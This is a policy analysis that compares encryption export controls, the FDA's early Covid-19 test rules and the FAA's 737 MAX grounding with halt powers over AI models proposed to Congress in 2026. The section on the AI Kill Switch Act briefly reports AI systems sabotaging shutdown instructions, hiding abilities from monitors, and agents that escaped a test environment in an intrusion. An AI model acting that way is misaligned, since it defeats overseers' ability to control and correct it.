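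Armies and spies had long been the main users of encryption, so the US government listed it as a munition, and exporters needed a State Department licence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the department generally let companies export commercial products with 40-bit keys, and made some exceptions for banks and for American companies' foreign subsidiaries. No law limited what encryption people could use inside the United States.

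The distinction between a weapon and a publication was sometimes unclear. In 1994 an engineer, Phil Karn, asked to export a cryptography textbook and a floppy disk containing the same code that was printed in the book. New America's *Doomed to Repeat History?* (2015), a history by critics of the controls, recounts that officials allowed the book to be exported but treated the disk as a munition.

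In late 1996 President Clinton moved control over commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop "key recovery" within two years, which meant keeping a spare key that police with legal authority could use to read the data. Products that already had key recovery could be exported with keys of any length. The government dropped the key recovery requirement in 1998, and in January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length to almost every country, but not to the seven it accused of sponsoring terrorism.

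Some controls remained after the government stopped limiting the strength of exported encryption products. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists a review of each product before sale, reports after export, and licences for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces.

### Did the work move abroad?

In June 1999, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a survey had found in December 1997. At least 167 used strong methods with keys longer than 56 bits, and the researchers judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average. The researchers, from George Washington University and the laboratory of the security company Network Associates, spent three weeks updating the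 count, mostly by searching the web, and also asked for information on specialist mailing lists. Americans for Computer Privacy, a computer-industry lobbying group, helped to pay for the work.

The survey showed that buyers could get strong encryption without an American supplier. Its count of 805 foreign products was probably too low, since the team expected to find more with more time. But the growth since 1997 is poor evidence of the controls' effect. The researchers did not recount American products, about 59% of the world total in 1997, so the counts don't show whether foreign products grew faster than American ones. Some of the growth also came from searching harder. Mexico's total rose from one to six because the team found five products from a single company that had existed since 1996. The government was also loosening the controls between the two counts.

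The survey also did not measure sales or use. In a 1998 report that the survey reprints, a committee advising the president on encryption exports warned that simply counting foreign products was not an accurate way to measure the effect of the controls.

Companies' actions are better evidence. Hoffman and colleagues report that three American firms, PGP, RSA and Sun, bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad so that they could ship products from countries with looser rules. The president's advisers found that the controls were pushing many other American companies to partner with foreign firms, which added the encryption to American programs. The advisers believed US policy had fostered encryption skills in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel.

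Their clearest case was Brokat, a German company founded in 1994. It won customers by offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in American web browsers, and within four years it had half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in 10% or less of its revenue, so the ban on a small component had helped a foreign company win a much larger business. Other foreign sellers used the controls in their advertising, much as Sakana did after the recall of 2026. For example, the Estonian company Cybernetica promised customers long keys and no export restrictions.

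Even so, it is unclear how much of this would have happened anyway. Hoffman and colleagues argue that many countries already had the expertise, so the technology was not slipping away from the United States. Researchers abroad submitted ten of the fifteen designs for the next US government encryption standard. The internet was creating demand everywhere, and some governments would have favoured their own suppliers whatever the United States did. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, projected that the controls would cost the United States $35 billion to $95 billion over five years, but the government lifted most of them less than two years later, so nobody could check the forecast.

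Some of the harm from export controls came from uncertainty about licences. In 1995 the State Department approved routine applications in less than a week on average. After licensing moved to the Commerce Department, the FBI and the NSA each had 30 days to review an application, and they often took 90. German exporters could wait two or three months for a licence on a new product, but they could promise delivery in advance because they knew the licence would come. American companies couldn't do this, and some lost contracts because bids were due within 30 days. The move did help with disputed applications. The State Department could hold these for months without explanation, while Commerce usually forced a decision. OpenAI's customers faced similar uncertainty in June 2026, when GPT-5.6 went into a preview with no fixed end date.

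### Weak encryption that outlasted the rule

American companies that wanted to sell worldwide could build a strong version of a product for the United States and a weak one for export, or sell the weak one to everybody. New America argues that many found two versions too expensive, so Americans also got weaker protection, although the controls did not restrict domestic sales. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software.

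The weak versions lasted longest on the web. Browsers and websites protect their connections with a set of rules called TLS. At the start of each connection, the two sides compare the encryption methods they support and should settle on the strongest. *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) explains that an early version of TLS included several deliberately weakened methods to comply with US export rules. Under the next version, developers were supposed to stop using them, but mainstream software kept supporting them.

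Some of the weakened methods used public keys of only 512 bits to set up a connection. Public keys have to be much longer than the keys described above, because attackers can use mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every value. By 2015 a 512-bit key was far too short. Feisty Duck, a publisher of security guides, estimated that someone could break one within hours for as little as $100.

In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK. An attacker sitting between a user and a website could push their connection onto weak export-grade encryption, break the key, and read or change what passed between them. The attack relied on bugs in many browsers, including Safari and Internet Explorer. Logjam, disclosed two months later, was a similar attack that exploited a flaw in TLS itself. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, did a week of computing on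 each of the two 512-bit numbers that most of the vulnerable servers shared. After that they could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds.

Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet for servers that still accepted the method FREAK exploited, and Adrian and colleagues did the same for Logjam.

| Flaw | Secure sites among the million most popular | All secure servers with certificates that browsers trust |
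|---|---|---|
| FREAK | 9.6% | 36.7% |
| Logjam | 8.4% | 3.4% |

These figures count servers that accepted weak encryption, not people whose connections were broken into. An attacker also needed control of some part of the victim's network. According to Infosec Institute's *The FREAK Vulnerability*, Matthew Green, a cryptographer who helped coordinate the disclosure, put the share at between 5.2% and 36.7% and thought most of the servers belonged to networks that deliver other companies' web pages. The operators of those networks could fix many servers at once, and the share fell to 6.5% within about a week. The NSA's website had also been vulnerable.

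The export rules explain why the weak methods existed, but not why they were still there fifteen years after the government relaxed the rules in January 2000. Companies could have removed them at any time after that, but many kept them so that old software could still connect. Obsolete methods that had nothing to do with export law survived in the same way. A regulator who makes companies build a weaker product should therefore also plan for its removal, because nobody else may have a strong reason to remove it.

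### What intelligence and police agencies feared losing

At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 10 June 1999, Barbara McNamara, the NSA's deputy director, made the government's case for export controls (*S. 798, the Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade*, 2002). She said that many of the world's communications were still unencrypted. Encryption had been cumbersome, but she expected foreign adversaries to adopt it once it was built into ordinary software. Intelligence also loses value with time, so a message that the NSA could eventually decrypt might still be read too late to be useful.

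The Justice Department feared that police with a valid warrant would seize evidence they couldn't read. James Robinson, who led its criminal division, hoped that companies would adopt key recovery for their own reasons, since employees often lose their keys. He accepted that criminals would not use it, because they would rather lose their data than let the police have it.

McNamara also disputed the argument about foreign products. She said they were often less secure than advertised, harder to use and less widely used than reported. Many came from the 32 other countries that had agreed with the United States to control encryption exports. But those countries applied the agreement differently, and the president's advisers noted that by 1996 Germany was already approving exports of 56-bit products to almost anyone.

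New America describes the aim of the controls as delay, and they probably achieved some. If they discouraged American companies from adding strong encryption to popular software, as the government's own study suggested, fewer people abroad would have used it by default. But the controls did little to stop anyone determined to get strong encryption. Free programs such as Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) were on the internet, and the university's researchers found a French magazine that came with several on a disc. People who used whatever software their computer came with stayed exposed, including some of the NSA's targets and a great many people who needed protection from thieves.

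Outsiders can't weigh these effects against each other. McNamara's best-known example, the breaking of Japanese naval codes before the battle of Midway, shows the value of reading an enemy's messages but not how many more the NSA could read because of export limits. The Economic Strategy Institute said the controls had no discernible effect on national security, but it had no access to the intelligence that would have shown one. Some supporters lost patience with the controls anyway. Senator John Kerry told the hearing that he had hoped they would slow the spread of encryption, but no longer believed the United States could shape the market alone.

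### How far the comparison with frontier models goes

Encryption and AI models are both software, which people can copy at almost no cost. Officials have also repeated at least one mistake from the encryption controls, which required foreigners to get an export licence to work on encryption for American companies. The government announced in September 1999 that it would drop this requirement, but the order of June 2026 applied the same kind of restriction to Anthropic's foreign employees.

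The R Street Institute argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as a warehouse that inspectors can visit. The history of the encryption program PGP supports this. A single programmer, Phil Zimmermann, wrote it and released it in 1991. People uploaded it only to American sites, but copies still reached foreign users, and a three-year criminal investigation of Zimmermann couldn't retrieve any of them.

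A frontier model that stays on its developer's servers is different because customers never receive a copy, which makes the servers a chokepoint. The June recall showed that it is easy to shut everyone out there but hard to shut out only foreigners. Published weights are like PGP in that users do receive a copy. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work on published weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

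Moving the work abroad would also be much harder for AI companies. RSA could get around the rules by hiring a few skilled people in another country. A company training a frontier model beyond the reach of American law would need tens of thousands of scarce chips, and would have to buy most of them from American designers, whose exports the government also controls. Only a handful of companies could attempt it. The 1990s are a better guide to what customers and foreign rivals will do, because a bank that can't get an American product can still buy a foreign one, as Brokat's customers did.

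The lasting harm is less likely to recur in the same form with AI models. Weak encryption survived because millions of separate servers kept accepting it, and it endangered even people with modern software. A developer can remove an overcautious filter from a hosted model for every user at once. If a developer removes some of a model's cyber skills before publishing its weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, that copy stays weaker but doesn't weaken anyone else's model. Restrictions could still cause lasting harm indirectly, because software flaws that a model would have found without them may stay unfixed for years.

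The courts never settled whether the controls violated the right to free speech. In May 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled that requiring a licence to publish encryption source code was an unconstitutional restraint, while judges elsewhere upheld the controls because they saw code as a working tool. A developer who wanted to publish a model's weights could also argue that the controls violated free speech, but the argument would probably be weaker, because people can read and learn from source code far more easily than from billions of numbers.

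The bill considered at the 1999 hearing would have allowed a product to be exported if a comparable one was available abroad, or would be within a year. This rule may suit AI better than it suited encryption. Officials and industry had argued for years about whether foreign encryption was comparable, but for AI models, government testers could settle that question with side-by-side comparisons like those CNAS proposes for safeguard bypasses. McNamara's objection would still apply, because an attacker may not know about the foreign model or bother to switch to it.

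## Two regulators with the power: the first US Covid-19 tests and the Boeing 737 MAX

Officials had to stretch export law to cover encryption and later AI models, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) have clear legal authority to keep unsafe products off the market and withdraw those already in use. Each still made one of the two errors possible with a halt power, which are blocking a useful product and failing to stop a dangerous one. In February 2020 the FDA barred laboratories from using their own Covid-19 tests while the only authorised test was failing in most of the laboratories that had it. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the FAA let the rest of the fleet fly until after a second crash killed 157 people.

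### One authorised test

American hospitals and universities often develop diagnostic tests for their own use. The FDA claimed authority over these tests but rarely enforced it, and *Modifying laboratory testing via home brew during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes years of controversy between the agency and the laboratories. The health secretary declared an emergency on 31 January 2020, and a further declaration on 4 February let the FDA issue emergency authorisations for tests. These were meant to speed products up and required less evidence than ordinary approval, but they created a new barrier for laboratories because the FDA now expected each one to have an authorisation before using its own coronavirus test on patients.

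In its first decision, the FDA authorised a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) one day after receiving the complete application, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022), a review by the health department's internal watchdog. The CDC sent kits to 115 laboratories. Ten public health laboratories had reported by 10 February that one of the kit's four components didn't work, and the number had risen to 26 by 12 February.

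An FDA official who visited the CDC later that month concluded that the design was sound and that contamination during manufacturing had caused the fault. According to *Invited commentary*, an article on the American response to the pandemic, the FDA waived its usual manufacturing quality rules when it authorised the test, and the CDC shipped kits before checking them. HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) adds that the CDC had no established process for developing test kits and gave the laboratory in charge few resources. The approval rule kept out competing tests but did not catch the fault in the authorised one.

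The FDA was slow to notice how bad the situation was because it dealt with test developers rather than the laboratories using the tests. Its officials assumed that dozens of public health laboratories were testing, until press reports suggested otherwise. On 21 February the CDC told them that only seven were, and that this was enough. Three days later the laboratories' association asked the FDA to let some of its members use their own tests. On 26 February the agency allowed laboratories to leave out the faulty component. On 29 February it let qualified laboratories start using their own tests before authorisation, as long as they validated them, notified the agency and applied within 15 business days.

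The United States and South Korea announced their first Covid-19 cases on the same day. *Coronavirus Testing* (2020), a page on the statistics website Worldometer, lists 472 American tests by 1 March and 109,591 South Korean tests by 2 March, based on official figures. About a week later, Medical Xpress (2020) reported just over 8,500 tests in the United States and more than 189,000 in South Korea. These figures exaggerate the difference in readiness, because South Korea was by then fighting a large known outbreak and had more people to test. But with so few tests, American officials couldn't know how large their own outbreak was.

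### How much of the delay the approval rule caused

The rule kept laboratories from using their own tests for 25 days, from 4 to 29 February. The main fault in the kits held up testing for about 16 of those days, from the first reports of it to the FDA's workaround. If the kits had worked, dozens of laboratories could have been testing by mid-February, and the rule would have mattered much less that month. Without the rule, some laboratories could have used their own tests when the kits failed. Because the two causes overlapped, nobody can divide the lost days between them, but what happened as each obstacle ended gives some idea of how much delay each caused.

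| Obstacle | When it applied | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty CDC kit | 10 to 26 February, longer for a few laboratories | 79 state and local laboratories were testing by 10 March; contractors released over a million tests in the first week of March |
| Need for FDA authorisation first | 4 to 29 February | Seven laboratories said within a week that they would start; 65 had by late March and 245 by 11 May |
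| Shortage of virus samples for checking new tests | Until mid to late March for most developers | The FDA accepted more artificial samples from 29 February |

The CDC itself reported the count of 79 laboratories, most of which were presumably using its repaired test. Repairing the kit therefore brought back far more laboratories in early March than lifting the rule did. The faulty test probably caused most of the shortage in February, and the rule made it worse by keeping out substitutes.

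The figure of seven laboratories understates the rule's effect, because a laboratory that expected to need permission was unlikely to have a test ready within a week. *Proceedings of the Clinical Microbiology Open 2022*, which gives clinical laboratories' side, says that the requirement delayed some tests because laboratories had little experience of applying to the FDA, and that many did not know they could apply. GAO, Congress's audit agency, concluded that the FDA's later decision not to object to unauthorised laboratory tests helped increase the supply of tests.

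Laboratories would have faced other obstacles even without the rule. They needed samples of the virus to check that their tests worked, and of the 226 developers who told the HHS Office of Inspector General that they had looked for such material, 173 found it hard to get. Until 27 February, the CDC recommended testing few people other than those who had been to China or met a known patient. Florida officials interviewed for *Preparing for the next pandemic* said they had been warned that using their own test would put their federal laboratory funding at risk. "We sat on our hands", one said of the four weeks to 28 February.

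### What happened when the FDA let go

The FDA soon made the opposite error. On 16 March it let developers sell antibody tests, which show whether someone has had the disease, without ever applying for authorisation. They only had to validate the test, notify the agency and include certain information with the product. By the end of April companies had put 164 such tests on the market. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that some of the tests sold without FDA review were problematic, and on 4 May the FDA told commercial manufacturers to apply for authorisation within ten business days.

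The rule of 29 February was a compromise between these two policies. A laboratory could start testing once it had done its own checks and told the FDA, and the agency could still review the evidence afterwards. A halt statute could do the same for AI models that defenders need, much as the limited preview of GPT-5.6 did informally. This suits a product that the developer can withdraw, such as a laboratory's test or a model on a company's own servers, but it wouldn't suit published weights.

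Commercial manufacturers had a similar freedom with tests of current infection, but few used it. Most applied for authorisation before they sold anything. One developer that didn't wait said insurers wouldn't pay for its unauthorised test, and authorisation also brought some protection from lawsuits. Companies may therefore accept a review without a legal order if customers, insurers or courts value the result.

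### A projection of 15 more crashes

The FAA's error began with a fault it had missed when it certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat differently on the wing, which affected its stability in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

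Most of what the public knows about the FAA's response comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). On 7 November the agency issued an emergency directive that told pilots to follow an existing procedure if the aircraft's tail controls moved by themselves. The directive did not mention MCAS because an FAA manager had removed the name from the draft. The agency later explained that an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency. Most pilots learned that the system existed from a message Boeing sent to airlines on 10 November.

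On 3 December the FAA assessed the risk of leaving the aircraft in service. It projected that a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over 30 years, with over 2,900 deaths, if pilots had the directive but Boeing never corrected the software. A review board in Seattle saw the assessment on 11 December, and the aircraft kept flying.

Officials expected Boeing to finish a correction by July 2019, so they were accepting a much smaller risk than 15 crashes. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for the full 30 years, the projected rate is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years (years of flying by a single aircraft). The fleet reached 387 aircraft in March 2019. A fleet of that size would have flown about 226 aircraft-years between December and July, with about a 2.4% chance of a crash, or one in 40.

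That figure, and so the case for waiting, depended on the FAA's assumption that 99 crews out of 100 would respond correctly when MCAS misfired. The evidence already suggested that fewer would. Two crews had faced the fault on the same Lion Air aircraft. The first recovered only because a third pilot travelling in the cockpit told them what to do, and the second crashed the next day. If one crew in ten failed, the expected number of crashes before July would rise to about 0.24, and if half failed, to about 1.2.

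In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a misfire and described the result as "catastrophic". The FAA's guidance was based on pilots responding within four seconds. The committee found no record that Boeing had told the FAA or its customers about the test.

It is unclear which senior FAA officials knew of the projection, and the agency refused to tell the committee. Ali Bahrami, its head of aviation safety, said he was not familiar with the details. In February 2019 he and colleagues described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". Boeing delivered nearly 150 more 737 MAXs between the two crashes.

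### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA lets some of Boeing's employees, called authorised representatives, check on its behalf that designs meet its rules. This means the government doesn't have to employ enough engineers to examine every part of every aircraft. Flying also became much safer over the two decades before the crashes, while the FAA was delegating this work. But the representatives work for the company whose designs they check. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of those who replied had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

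The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented four cases in the MAX programme in which representatives failed to speak up for the FAA's interests. In 2013 one of them agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of a Boeing meeting, calling MCAS new could mean "a greater certification and training impact". Others raised the right questions inside Boeing, including whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but the company didn't address them properly and the FAA never heard about them. The committee accepts that not all of this broke the rules.

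The FAA also lost track of the design. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, and hours later the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave the system out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

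Even an honest and independent agency can be deceived, so the deception doesn't by itself show regulatory capture. Better evidence is that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing, as they did over lightning protection on the 787. In a draft internal survey, 49% of the FAA employees who replied believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 43% thought it delegated too much to industry. Bahrami had spent four years at the trade association that represents Boeing before he returned to the FAA in 2017, though he played no part in certifying the MAX.

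Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that the committee's Republicans called it "partisan". The report's conclusion that the FAA was captured is open to argument, but the surveys, minutes and risk analysis are harder to dismiss because they come from Boeing and the FAA.

Government AI testers may depend on developers even more than the FAA depended on Boeing, because developers have the models, the computing power and most of the people who understand the models. OpenAI's experts helped officials review GPT-5.6, and Anthropic has promised staff and computing power for joint research with the government. This help makes tests better, but officials who rely on it may find it hard to halt a model against the company's wishes. A law that lets the government halt models could reduce this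 dependence by funding the government's own testers and protecting company employees who report concerns directly to those testers.

The FAA's draft review of MCAS in February 2019 also showed a weakness in judging safety by compliance. FAA staff found that Boeing had not broken the rules, although the system had already helped to bring down an aircraft. A halt power that officials could use only after a developer had broken a rule, or its own safety framework, would fail in the same way if no rule covered the danger.

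### Three days in March 2019

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The next day the FAA told other countries that it had no data to justify action. By 12 March regulators in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Singapore and several other countries had grounded the aircraft. That evening the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, said that the agency's review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft".

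The next morning Boeing showed Bahrami that the two flights that crashed had followed similar paths, and told him that a part found in the wreckage was in the position in which MCAS can activate. Bahrami told Elwell that they had to ground the fleet. The FAA issued the order at 3 pm, citing the new evidence and improved satellite data. This was 135 days after the Lion Air crash and 100 days after the risk analysis.

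The FAA and the foreign regulators disagreed about the burden of proof. The FAA wanted evidence of a shared cause before grounding an aircraft it had already certified. Foreign regulators treated two similar crashes of a new model within five months as enough reason to ground it until somebody could explain them. Their approach would have grounded a safe aircraft if the second crash had been unrelated. But passengers could have travelled on other aircraft, so the mistake would have harmed airlines and Boeing without putting many people in danger.

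A needless halt does more harm when nothing can replace the product. Laboratories had no substitute for the CDC's test in February 2020, so every day of delay left infected people undetected. Cyber defenders who lost Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 had a partial substitute in weaker models. A regulator deciding how much evidence to demand before a halt should therefore ask what people will use in the meantime.

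### The return to service, and what has changed since

The 737 MAX stayed on the ground in the United States for 20 months. On 18 November 2020 the FAA let it return on several conditions:

- MCAS had to compare both sensors and stay off if they disagreed. It could activate only once each time the nose rose too high, and never more strongly than pilots could counter with the control column.
- Boeing had to make a warning that the two sensors disagreed work on every aircraft. It had known since 2017 that the warning did not work on most of them.
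- Airlines had to separate some of the wiring that controls the tail, and give each stored aircraft a sensor test and a test flight before it carried passengers.
- Pilots had to train in a simulator, which Boeing had designed and marketed the aircraft to avoid.

The FAA's head, Steve Dickson, flew the modified aircraft before he signed the order ending its US grounding. European and Canadian regulators did their own reviews and let it return in January 2021. The long grounding also gave engineers time to find problems unrelated to the crashes. In January 2020, for instance, updated software stopped a test aircraft's flight computers from starting properly, although it had worked in simulators.

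Congress changed how the FAA delegates certification work in December 2020. Under the new law, the FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who acts for it, managers may not pressure those employees, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about their designs. The FAA also took back from Boeing the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX.

The agency acted much faster the next time. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, and the FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day. It let them fly again that month after inspections, but capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month until Boeing improved its quality control. The decision to ground the aircraft was easier than the one in 2018, because the danger was clear without a statistical analysis.

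The accident also showed that the reforms had not fixed the FAA's supervision of Boeing's factories. Mike Whitaker, then head of the agency, told senators that it had been "too hands off" before the accident. In autumn 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates and raised the production limit to 42 a month. An agency can apparently learn to use its power to stop a product without becoming much better at finding faults before release.

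### Aviation's evidence and AI's

The FAA had much better evidence than any AI regulator has. Flight recorders and satellites showed what each aircraft had done, and engineers used an established method to turn faults into expected deaths. Countries also broadly agree on what an aircraft must do to be certified, so one regulator can check another's work. Officials judging a safeguard bypass in an AI model have no similar record of past accidents, and they can't say how many attacks the bypass would lead to in a year. Developers and governments have no agreed test for how serious a bypass is. Accident investigators can work out why an aircraft crashed, but a victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used.

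One proposal before Congress would model an AI regulator on the FAA, but a new agency would start without such evidence. It would seldom act in time if it waited for the kind of proof the FAA wanted in March 2019. If it acted on suspicion instead, developers would have little data to prove it wrong, which is another reason for suspensions to expire by default. Mandatory reports of incidents and near misses would gradually give the agency a record to judge by.

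In December 2018 the FAA had the authority to ground the 737 MAX and a staff analysis warning of the danger, but it let the aircraft keep flying. This weakens the claim that danger notices fail mainly because their recipients can't act on them. Nothing required a senior official to read the analysis or explain why the risk was acceptable. The public learned of the analysis at a hearing in December 2019.

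A law that lets officials halt a model could also require them to respond to warnings. If the government's own testers judged a model dangerous, a named official would have to suspend it within a few days or give written reasons for not suspending it, which an inspector general or a court could examine later. The same deadline could apply to requests to release a product. Under that rule, the FDA would have had to answer laboratories that wanted to use their own Covid-19 tests soon after the authorised test failed in February 2020. It took 19 days from the first reports of the failure to let them do so.

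## The halt powers proposed to the US Congress in 2026

No American law lets officials halt AI models the way the FAA can ground aircraft, and in 2026 members of Congress and AI companies proposed several such laws. The proposals differ most in how much evidence officials would need, whether a judge must agree before a model goes offline, and how long it may stay offline. None had become law by early December. Any bill still pending will lapse when a new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both houses, according to Parekh (2026) in the technology newsletter *AI*.

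### Two House bills and Anthropic's framework

The main bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Most of it concerns disclosure and outside audits, and the forum essay *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a visibility bill at heart". But Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

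Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a different power the same month. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large developers to be able to suspend or shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. In June, Anthropic (2026) had already published its Advanced AI Framework, which offers lawmakers a set of options to combine.

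| | Anthropic's June framework | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Over 10^25 training operations, from a company with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending | Over 10^26 training operations, from any company | Over $100 million of computing power, from a company earning at least $500 million a year from such systems |
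| Trigger | A finding of significant catastrophic risk in one of four areas, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A "covered incident" that has already happened |
| Standard of proof | The developer's or outside evaluator's own conclusion | A preliminary determination, then "adequate evidence" at a hearing | The Secretary's determination |
| Who decides | An agency, or a court at its request | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
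| How long it lasts | Until the developer corrects the violation | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No limit |
| Appeal | Fast court review | Department hearing, then a court once the order is final | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours, or an appeals court within 60 days |
| How it ends | The developer corrects the violation | Commerce must lift it once the developer meets its conditions or the risk has passed | No set conditions |

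The four areas in Anthropic's framework are biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

The FRONTIER Act's trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Under a literal reading, a model that carries such a chance today meets the test even if the incident would be years away. A court might give the word "imminent" more weight, but only after a final order.

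An order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the halted model's outputs. Developers often use one model's answers to train the next, so a long order could delay a company's next generation of models. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The AI Kill Switch Act would allow intervention much later. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text lets the Secretary act only after an incident, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its abilities from monitors, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

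The bill excludes incidents during structured testing. Its text is dated eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, the case that best supports the bill. OpenAI could have argued that the bill didn't cover the intrusion because the agents had escaped from a test. Officials could have replied that the test ended when the agents left their closed environment.

Anthropic's framework is too restrictive, in contrast to the FRONTIER Act's loose trigger. One of the framework's safeguards would bar an agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. If the NSA found a danger that both the developer and its outside evaluator had missed, the agency could act only if it could also show that the evaluation was missing or inadequate.

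### The leaked bill, OpenAI's blueprint and the November plan

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control. Outside evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

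Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Commerce would then have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluators' findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

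Anthropic's spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the company's June framework. That is fair for the court, since the framework lists court enforcement among its options, but harder to accept for evaluators and state law. In June Anthropic wanted the government to set standards for evaluators and explore licensing them, whereas Hashim reports that the draft would let evaluators certify themselves and give Commerce no power to set standards. Anthropic had also opposed overriding state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. The draft would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

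The FRONTIER Act would override much of the same state law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the same three states' laws as the bill's target, but the bill would replace them with licensed evaluators and federal rules.

OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June asked for much less. It would give CAISI a fixed time to test each frontier model before release, but no power to block the release. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI would also write recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". The government would learn more about each model, but officials who found a serious danger would have to look for an older law to use, as they did in June.

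Amodei's November plan, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), goes furthest because it would restrict how companies develop models as well as how they release them. He calls it an early outline of legislation. Its five elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. The government could block risky training runs. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, whether or not anyone had found the model dangerous. Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

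Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh. A company that thinks 60 days is right but waits 14 may be protecting itself against rivals that don't wait at all, which is the usual argument for a rule that binds everyone. Critics can answer that 14 days is the only wait Anthropic has been willing to accept for itself.

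### Who gains from the rules

Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture". The charge is that the leading companies want rules they can afford and smaller rivals can't. Evaluations, reports and security programmes cost a similar amount whatever a company's size. If they cost $20 million a year, for example, that would be 4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.04% for one with $50 billion.

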